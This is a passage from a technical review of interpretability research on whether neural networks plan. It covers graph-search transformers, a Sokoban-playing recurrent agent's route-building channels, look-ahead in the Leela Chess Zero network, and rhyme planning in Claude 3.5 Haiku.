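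Under gradient descent, $\mu$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{\mu} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\left(d^* - F(\mu)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $K$ is the number of places in the current thought, and $d^*$ is the number of roads from them to the correct next place. $F(\mu)$ is that number of roads averaged over all places the roads could lead to, weighted by the probability the network currently gives each place. $F(\mu)$ rises with $\mu$, so $\mu$ stops growing once $F(\mu)$ equals $d^*$.

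For example, suppose P has roads to Q and R, both of these lead to X, and only R leads to Y. A sixth place, Z, is unreachable. The current thought holds P, Q and R, and the correct next place is Y. Two roads lead to X and only one leads to Y, so a large $\mu$ would favour X. The formula gives a final $\mu$ of about 0.89, which makes X only 1.7 times as likely as Y. At $\mu = 10$, X would be about 320 times as likely.

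If the correct place has as many incoming roads as any other, $\mu$ grows without limit. This happens at the first step on the five-place map, where B and E each have one road from A. B and E still tie, because the same $\mu$ applies to both. The limit on $\mu$ is therefore needed only to explain why branches survive when their road counts differ.

As a two-layer network trained, the gap between its attention to roads from the newest places and its attention to all other roads grew for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off, as predicted. This gap doesn't show how evenly the network spreads its attention among the roads from the newest places. The same pattern appeared in the third and fourth thoughts before the network had trained on them, which suggests that it had learned a step it could repeat.

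This training gives the network a target at each step. Gu and Fu asked what happens when only the last step has one. They studied random graphs with few loops, using a network with a separate layer for each search step. When every step had a target, all the layers came close to the ideal mixture of places, and the final vector's cosine similarity to the ideal was about 0.7. When only the last step had a target, that similarity was about 0.36.

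The proposed explanation is that the training signal weakens as it travels back through the layers. If each place has four roads out on average, every extra step between a layer and the answer halves the signal. By this formula, the earliest layers should suffer most, and the effect should be small with only three steps. In the experiment, however, the later layers stalled, so the result supports step-by-step targets better than it supports the explanation. The targets also provide much of the solution, since they specify either the ideal vector or the full set of reachable places, so learning to keep several branches this way is a weaker kind of emergence than learning to do so from a single path.

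### Searches written out as text

Researchers have also trained language models on complete records of searches. Lehnert and colleagues (2024) trained Searchformer on records of A*, a forward search that next examines the place with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. According to Ma and Sojoudi, the model then improved on the search it had imitated after further training.

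The records get long because they include places that turn out to be useless. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) attributes Searchformer's declining performance on harder problems to this growing text. Its system keeps the text in an external memory and gives a small transformer only the block it needs for the current step. The transformer outputs actions, new instructions for the memory and a pointer to the next block.

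Trained from scratch, this system solved over 99% of new problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting pancakes by flipping part of the stack. It also solved 92% of Tower of Hanoi problems with 1 to 15 disks, although the researchers had held some instructions out of training. Most errors came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. A version with a simpler memory, in which the network can reach only the top item, handled up to 20 disks and carried out depth-first search in mazes without loops. These results show that a transformer can reliably execute the steps of a search when researchers supply the algorithm through training examples and an external loop keeps track of the memory.

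Reasoning models are language models that learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their training doesn't normally prescribe a search algorithm. Futuhi and Sturtevant report that Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave such models planning puzzles along with the algorithm for solving them. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the models did not reason more as the problems got harder.

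This result concerns models from 2025, and low accuracy alone doesn't show that they failed to search. Tower of Hanoi, a standard puzzle in this work, requires no search once the model has the algorithm, but it takes $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. If a model got one move in 10,000 wrong and never recovered, it would solve the 15-disk puzzle in only about 4% of its attempts.

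A more direct test would check the written steps. On a graph, Ma and Sojoudi count a move as valid if it goes to an unvisited exit, or back to the previous place when no such exit remains. The same check on a reasoning model's text would distinguish a systematic search from guesses that happen to reach the goal. It would miss any search the model doesn't write down.

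## Does an agent trained only on reward learn to plan?

A recurrent network can also work through many steps without outputting any of them. Researchers have analyzed in unusual detail one such network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It learned from less information than the graph networks did. It received only points for how well it played, with no correct routes or records of searches to learn from.

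### A game with permanent mistakes

The Sokoban levels used in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push one into a wall or another box. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved. A player who always fills the nearest target first can easily block the way to the others.

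The agent uses a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps 32 activations for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's activations by combining information about the board, the activations of the layer below and its own earlier activations, all from that square and the squares around it. It uses the same weights for every square. A separate connection passes each square a summary of the whole board.

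The agent runs through its three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of computation in a row. Each run is called a tick. The activations carry over to the next move, so the agent can continue a computation it started several moves earlier.

During training, the agent gains a point for pushing a box onto a target, loses one for pushing it off, and gains ten for finishing the level. It also receives a small penalty for every step. It counts as model-free because it has no built-in model or search. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained solved 97.3% of new levels similar to those it had trained on.

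### Thinking before moving

Guez and colleagues found that the agent plays better if it has to stand still at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these "thinking steps", but the network keeps computing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in a newly trained agent of the same design. That agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels with six thinking steps, and the gain was slightly smaller with 16.

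The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions, but it also helped on levels where filling a target early is a mistake. On the levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time.

The agent sometimes gains time voluntarily by walking in a small circle without touching any box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles happen at the start of a level, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the agent first had to stand still for six steps. When the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of cases. The circles therefore seem to have the same effect as standing still.

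If the agent uses the extra time to search, it should need more time when the important facts are further away. Bush and colleagues tested this with levels that contain a corridor, with a target at the entrance, a box next to it, and a second box and target at the far end. The level becomes unsolvable if the agent makes the obvious first move of pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target, because this seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long. It needed one thinking step to reach that rate at 6 squares, two at 10, and three at 14.

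We would expect this behavior from a search that spreads a few squares further with every step, but a set of rules of thumb that takes several steps to compute could also produce it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues said they couldn't rule out this second explanation.

### A plan made of arrows

To look for plans inside the agent, Bush and colleagues asked two questions about each square of the board:

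- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, in which direction next time?
- Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction next time?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The board doesn't show the answers, because they depend on what the agent will do later. If you draw the directions on the board as arrows, they form routes for the agent and for the boxes.

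The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answers from the 32 activations at a single square. Averaged over the five answers, the probes' F1 scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.87 to 0.93 for the box pushes, depending on the layer. Probes given only the contents of the same square on the board scored 0.23 for steps and 0.25 for pushes.

That comparison is a bit too easy, since one square of the board contains little information about its surroundings. Bush and colleagues also gave the board probes the eight neighbouring squares. The probes' scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below those of probes given a single square of the agent's activations.

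The agent could instead have stored its plan as an ordered list of moves. To check this, the researchers trained probes on an entire layer to predict the move a given number of steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan is therefore organised by place rather than time, so an arrow indicates what will happen at a square but not when.

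The arrows also improve while the agent stands still. Five thinking steps give it 15 extra ticks, and over those ticks the decoded arrows matched its later behaviour better and better. (This measures agreement with what the agent went on to do, so by itself it could just mean that the agent was settling on a course, good or bad.)

Individual levels show how the plans change. In one, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target. One box could reach no other target, and after a few ticks the arrows for the other box led elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-level, the arrows moved to a route around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of the five published examples. The agent also formed routes from boxes to targets on boards where it wasn't present and couldn't move anything, though on some of them the plan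 later vanished. Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the agent revises a plan in ordinary play.

### Forcing the long way round

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the arrows affect what the agent does. They built 200 levels in which the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they repeated the intervention with random weights of similar size.

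| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because there were only two routes, so anything that disturbed the short one could send the agent down the other. The random results for the agent's path also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The trained weights still did much better, except for box routes in the first layer, where the gap was smaller.

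Another experiment gives stronger evidence, because helping an agent is harder than making it play worse. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without thinking steps. The researchers added one arrow, either for the agent, leading into the corridor, or for the box, leading out of the way. When they added it in the right layer, the agent could solve levels it otherwise failed, much as it can with extra thinking time.

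Bush and colleagues also tracked the plans during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million, then measured how well probes could read the arrows in each copy and how many more levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. This would be weak evidence on its own, because many abilities improve early in training, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

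The agent in the 2024 paper gained most of its benefit from thinking in the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels, which would mean that the same training produced both planning and shortcuts.

### How a route grows

The 2024 paper calls its evidence for a plan conclusive but reports very little evidence of search. It found neither two plans represented at the same time nor anything that would choose between them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found both by examining the weights directly.

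The researchers studied the agent's channels. Each channel is a grid of activations, one for each square of the board, and each of the three layers has 32 channels, for a total of 96. Many channels represent future moves in a single direction. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for the agent's own movements and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

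Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The agent stores its plan as arrows on squares, and one arrow per square isn't enough when one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down. The agent keeps the later arrow in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

The weights between channels make the routes grow. They come in small 3 by 3 grids called kernels, which determine how a square's new value depends on the old values around it. One kind copies an arrow one square forward, in the direction of the push. Another copies it one square backward. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty row and the target is on square 6. The agent has to push right from squares 1 to 5. In an idealised version of the network, the box-right channel fills up like this:

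| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

The first two arrows come from weights that detect boxes and targets. The forward kernel then extends the route from the box, and the backward kernel extends it from the target, until the two halves meet. This is the bidirectional search from the five-place road map, except that all boxes and targets can extend their routes at the same time. Bush and colleagues had already seen this pattern in the decoded arrows.

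In the last row, the forward kernel would also put an arrow on square 6, past the end of the route, but a negative contribution at the target cancels it. Walls also produce negative values. Together, the kernels and these negative values encode part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible. The agent has therefore learned a partial model of the game without being given one.

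Other kernels turn a route by copying an arrow from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

### Backing out of a dead end

The same kernels can also erase a route. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back along the route one square at a time, just as the arrows spread outward.

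Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20 by 20 level. At a fork, the route growing back from the target continued up instead of turning, because the kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger. It then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the fork. The other branch then became active there and grew until it met the route coming from the box.

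To test whether the negative values caused this, the researchers made the values at the second wall positive. The dead-end route survived, and the agent's plan went straight through the wall. They tried the same change in 512 levels, at moments when a planned route had collapsed next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because competition between routes can also make arrows disappear in those channels.

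### One box, two equal routes

Suppose a box has to move down and right over open floor to reach its target. It can go down first or right first, and both routes are the same length. When the agent sees the board, both routes begin to appear in its channels, and extension kernels lengthen them from the box and from the target. For a while, the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square are about equal, so the agent represents two incompatible plans at once.

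The agent can only push the box one way, and the choice comes from connections between the short-term channels. At each square, an arrow strengthens itself and weakens arrows in other directions. In an example with made-up weights, the "down" and "right" arrows both start at 1. At every update, "down" becomes 1.6 times its old value minus the old value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus the old value of "down".

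| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.24 |

A small difference in the weights is enough to break the tie. In the real agent, "down" also strengthens itself more than "right" does, and the route starting with "down" wins by the end of the second move's computation. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

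The agent's weights showed no sign of this competition in the first 10 million training steps. The full pattern was present by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, and it kept getting stronger afterwards.

The agent usually picks the shorter of two routes because all routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first. It doesn't compare their lengths. The researchers showed this by starting the agent with two partial routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer route, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter one.

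This matters because Bush and colleagues define planning to include evaluating plans by their consequences. The agent does reject routes that hit walls, and it resolves conflicts over targets. But its choice between two workable routes depends on which one connects first and how strong each route's activations are. No one has found a separate estimate of how much reward each route would bring. Taufeeque and colleagues still regard the activations as a kind of learned value, and so call the agent a learned optimiser. I think it evaluates plans, but more crudely than a chess program that scores each line of play.

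### From the plan to the next move

The network still has to turn the plan into a single action. The channels for the agent's movement copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. They also contain routes from the agent to the boxes. Four more channels extract the direction marked at the agent's current square, and another four copy that direction to every square on the board, where the final layers read it.

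Taufeeque and colleagues checked these roles by changing the channels at 10,000 moments of play and counting how often the agent switched to an action they had chosen. Changing the last four channels worked 99.7% of the time. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and changing the agent's movement channels only 53.2%, partly because those channels don't matter while the agent is pushing a box. Interventions with the earlier kind of probe worked 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The researchers think the probes had given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't drive it.

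They also tested how much the agent depends on stored plans. They erased what a channel carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the board and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as erasing the 37 other channels.

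Understanding the kernels also helped the researchers fix a failure. On boards much larger than the ones in training, routes fade after 10 to 15 squares and never connect. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the agent's activations by a constant made the routes last longer, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. It needed a small probe in place of its final layers, which accept only boards of the original size. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop on a level of this size, so 1.2 is probably correct. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. The fix supports the explanation of why large levels fail, but it doesn't test the extension kernels alone, because it also scaled other weights.

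Parts of the agent's behaviour remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving an irrelevant obstacle slightly can also change which plan it picks. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

### Does the grid do most of the work?

One objection is that this architecture makes planning easy to learn. The networks in *ALPINE* had to learn from examples which places have a road between them. The DRC agent doesn't have to learn the equivalent, because its activations have the same layout as the board and each kernel connects neighbouring squares. Training only has to find a few small patterns of weights, which the architecture applies at every square and every tick.

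Sokoban also suits the method because, as Bush and colleagues point out, it has obvious places to start searching: the boxes for forward search and the targets for backward search. Many other problems don't have such obvious starting points.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more agents from different random starting weights. All four developed short-term and long-term path channels along with forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. This makes it unlikely that the first agent was a fluke. But all four share its architecture, so they can't show what would happen without the grid.

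Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents with one tick per move and with nine, and in a ResNet, which passes the board through a stack of layers without the DRC's repeated ticks. Repeated ticks are therefore not essential, although the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 played Sokoban much worse than their DRC agent. Like the DRC, a ResNet still applies the same small kernels across a grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, but the probing results there are preliminary, and that game also takes place on a grid.

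In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung tested whether a group of AI research agents, built on language models, could rediscover what Bush and colleagues had found. They gave the research agents the original question and a trained Sokoban agent, but withheld the findings. Over three runs, the research agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. They did best at finding readable representations of the future and worse at interventions, and they didn't discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. The study didn't look for planning in other game-playing agents.

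This partly supports the basic probing results, since the research agents had to choose for themselves what to look for. But it isn't a fully independent replication, because Chung is also an author of the original paper. A language model did the scoring, although a blinded expert largely agreed with its scores. The research agents had no web access, but the 2025 paper may have been in their underlying models' training data.

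The objection therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The grid provides the map, and the evidence shows that reward alone can then train a network to build routes on it, discard the ones that fail and act on the result. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

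## Does a chess network look ahead or recognise patterns?

The Sokoban agent learned from reward alone, whereas the network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, learned to choose moves by imitating the results of a search. Once trained, the network can pick a move in a single forward pass, without a search program. It might do so by working out what will happen next, or by recognising features of the position that usually go with good moves.

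### How the results of a search become weights

Leela's network has two main outputs. The policy gives every legal move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In a normal game, both guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts from the current position again and again, follows a series of moves to a position it hasn't examined yet, and gets a value for it from the network. It then averages that value into the record of every move along the way. At each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest

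$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $c$ grows slowly during the search.

This rule lets the search override the policy. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 0.8, 91 visits and an average value of 0.1, while a sacrifice has a probability of 0.05, 9 visits and an average value of 0.6. With $c = 2$, the quiet move scores 0.27 and the sacrifice 0.70, so the search now selects the sacrifice.

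During training, the engine plays against itself and searches before every move. Each move's share of the visits then becomes the right answer for the policy. If a search gave 70% of its visits to a knight move, 25% to a queen move and 5% to a pawn move, and the policy had predicted 20%, 70% and 10%, the slopes of the error for the three scores are −0.50, +0.45 and +0.05. Gradient descent raises the score of the knight move and lowers the other two. Over many games, the policy learns to predict in one pass where a search would spend its visits. (According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied learned from searches that an earlier model had run, which is a similar objective.)

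Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, call the general process internalisation. Under their definition, a network internalises a slow procedure if it gives the same output on every input in less time. The slow procedure is one that calls a network of the same kind many times. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from its own searches. Leela's policy fits the definition only loosely, because it approximates the search and sometimes favours a different move.

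A network can also learn the answers of a step-by-step procedure without learning the steps. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to write out running totals, such as 2, 1, 4 for the inputs 2, 4, 3 if the total wraps around at 5. They then gradually removed the written steps until the network gave only the final total, 4. As they removed more steps, accuracy fell on inputs drawn from a different distribution. Wide networks also succeeded more often than deep ones with the same number of parameters, which would be surprising if each layer took over one of the written steps. They also proved that a simplified transformer can learn one task that is computationally hard to learn directly from data by first writing out the steps and then internalising them.

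We therefore can't tell whether Leela's network looks ahead from its training on search results or from its strong play. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a similar transformer on the evaluations of another engine, Stockfish. Without a search program around it, their network played about as well as Leela's policy. They first called the paper *Grandmaster-level chess without search*, but the conference version is titled *Amortized planning with large-scale transformers*. "Without search" meant that the network ran without a search program, which leaves open what it computed in each pass.

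### Three signs of look-ahead

To find positions where look-ahead was likely, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a known best line of play for both sides. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela's policy got wrong, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight from f4 to g6 with check. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. The knight initially blocks the rook, which can't reach h4 until the knight moves.

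The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice of move a lot but the weaker network's very little. They then copied activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, copying had the most effect at the square they had changed. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became important, and in late layers, the square where the first move lands did.

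They measured these effects in log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. They also took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role, which averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

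The second experiment tested an attention head in layer 12, L12H12, which often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. Blocking such links for the piece making the third move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

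The third experiment used a probe modelled on L12H12. It compares the activations on the first move's landing square, $h_{t_1}$, with those on every square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$. After layer 12, it identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

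Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but the network may still find the later move by recognising a pattern. Many chess players would know the knight sacrifice and rook mate as a pattern, and a network that had stored this pattern might also represent the rook move on h4. For many of these puzzles, the results do rule out the possibility that the network rates the knight move without representing anything that comes after it.

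The selection of puzzles also limits the result. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the unfiltered collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so some of these mechanisms may be specialised for sacrifices.

### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes read the fifth move's landing square less accurately than the third's. For the seventh, accuracy was low but higher than on a random network, which suggests that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

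Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth landed elsewhere. The effect was barely visible when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. The effect of patching the third move's square depended on the first two moves in the same way, so Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances.

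No single head does this in every position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player continues on another square. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, patching any single head has little effect. The network might spread the work over many heads in those positions, or it might look ahead less. Either way, the results fit several partly specialised mechanisms better than one search procedure that works the same way in every position.

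### Finding a mate and playing another move

The network solved all of these puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) looked instead at cases where it seemed to find the right move and then chose another. They used the logit lens, which shows what move a network would choose if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the normalisation steps, and passed the result to the policy's output.

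In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the table gives the probability (%) of four queen moves at different points:

| Read after | Takes on f1 (correct) | Takes on h2 | To c8 | To d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
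| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 |

Before the first layer, the most likely move is a rook move to d2, at 41%. After layer 0, the four most likely moves are all queen captures, and the correct one already ranks first. A simple preference for captures could explain this, so the correct move's early lead is not evidence of look-ahead.

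From there to layer 11, the capture on f1 stays ahead, but the losing capture on h2 usually keeps a probability above 20%. Layer 12 then separates the two. It contains L12H12, the head that passes information back from the third move. When the researchers cut that head's link between the two landing squares, the correct move's final probability dropped from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network's remaining support for that move depended partly on look-ahead.

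Layer 13 lowers the correct move's probability to 31% and raises that of other moves, including a quiet knight move at 12%. The last layer then mistakenly ranks the queen's retreat to c8 first. When the same network is given the position after each move, its value output gives a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat.

The probability of the knight sacrifice on g6 developed differently. It stayed below 10% up to layer 7, while a rook move attacking Black's queen reached 69% at layer 4. The sacrifice became the most probable move at layer 9. Its probability reached 53% at layer 12 and fell to 33% at layer 13, but in this case the last layer raised it to 71%.

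### How often this happens, and why

Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles like the f1 mate "forgotten puzzles". Using the filters from the earlier study, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct preceding moves.

Part of this number may be coincidence, because early layers favour captures and checks, which are often the solutions to puzzles, and a puzzle counts as forgotten if any layer before the last finds the answer. The researchers therefore repeated the three look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the L12H12 link again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved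 puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore present in many of these positions, though the averages can't show that it produced the right answer in each one.

Their explanation is that the last layers favour safe play. Among the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move instead. To follow this preference through the layers, they used scores from an older version of Stockfish for features such as king safety. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$ and $\Delta c_m$ is the change that the move makes to a feature, the layer's preference is

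$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

For example, if a layer gives 80% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that worsens it by 30, its preference for king safety is $8 - 6 = 2$. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers put increasing weight on the player's own safety.

The researchers then changed the activations after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it now failed some puzzles it had solved before.

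This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that the change only uncovers answers the network had already computed, because the changed network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A general push towards aggressive moves would help with both these puzzles and the ones some layer had already solved, since puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive.

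When the researchers ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. Gradient descent would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution if these positions had come up in training, so the training objective did not cause the failures. The positions probably never came up, and the policy applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. This resembles the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs that Tsilivis and colleagues found after internalisation.

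The late layers also make the network play much better. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the one cut off after layer 12 was rated 1356, compared with 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network.

### One line of play or several?

There is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but the forgotten puzzles show that it doesn't reliably act on the result. There is less evidence that it searches, in the sense of comparing several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues examined only the winning line in each puzzle. The logit lens shows several first moves competing, but not whether the network has worked out what follows each one.

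Cruz looked for alternative lines in a separate set of 609 puzzles. Corrupting the squares that matter to one sequence of moves often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it holds information about both. However, a network that scored each first move separately would also switch, because lowering the best move's score would leave the next-best move with the highest score. Taufeeque and colleagues went further in Sokoban, where they found two routes active at once and the connections through which one suppresses the other.

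The evidence for look-ahead is also incomplete for the opponent's moves. A chess search has to take the opponent's best reply into account, but in Cruz's experiments, patching the landing squares of the second and fourth moves had no significant direct effect when no other move landed on those squares. Probes could still read information about these replies. Jenner and colleagues, who got the same patching result for the second move, suggest that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. A better test of whether Leela's network searches would use positions where the opponent has two plausible replies and only one refutes the first move.

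## Do language models plan the text they write?

Unlike a chess network, which outputs a single move, a language model writes a long series of tokens, so researchers can test whether a word it will write later already affects the word it writes now. Rhyming couplets suit such tests because the second line must end in a rhyme, but many different words can lead up to it.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce this same text by either of two methods. It could improvise, writing sensible words one after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end. This is risky because, for example, no common word both fits and rhymes after "His hunger was extremely". Or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

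### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" internally before writing it. They used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model. It translates the model's activations into a long list of numbers called features, nearly all zero on any given input. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. By tracing which features raise or lower which others, researchers can follow how the model arrives at a word.

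Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The end of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyming sound, which had activated the features for both words. The "rabbit" features then promoted features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. When they also added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. The same changes at other positions had no effect on the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word at the line break made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

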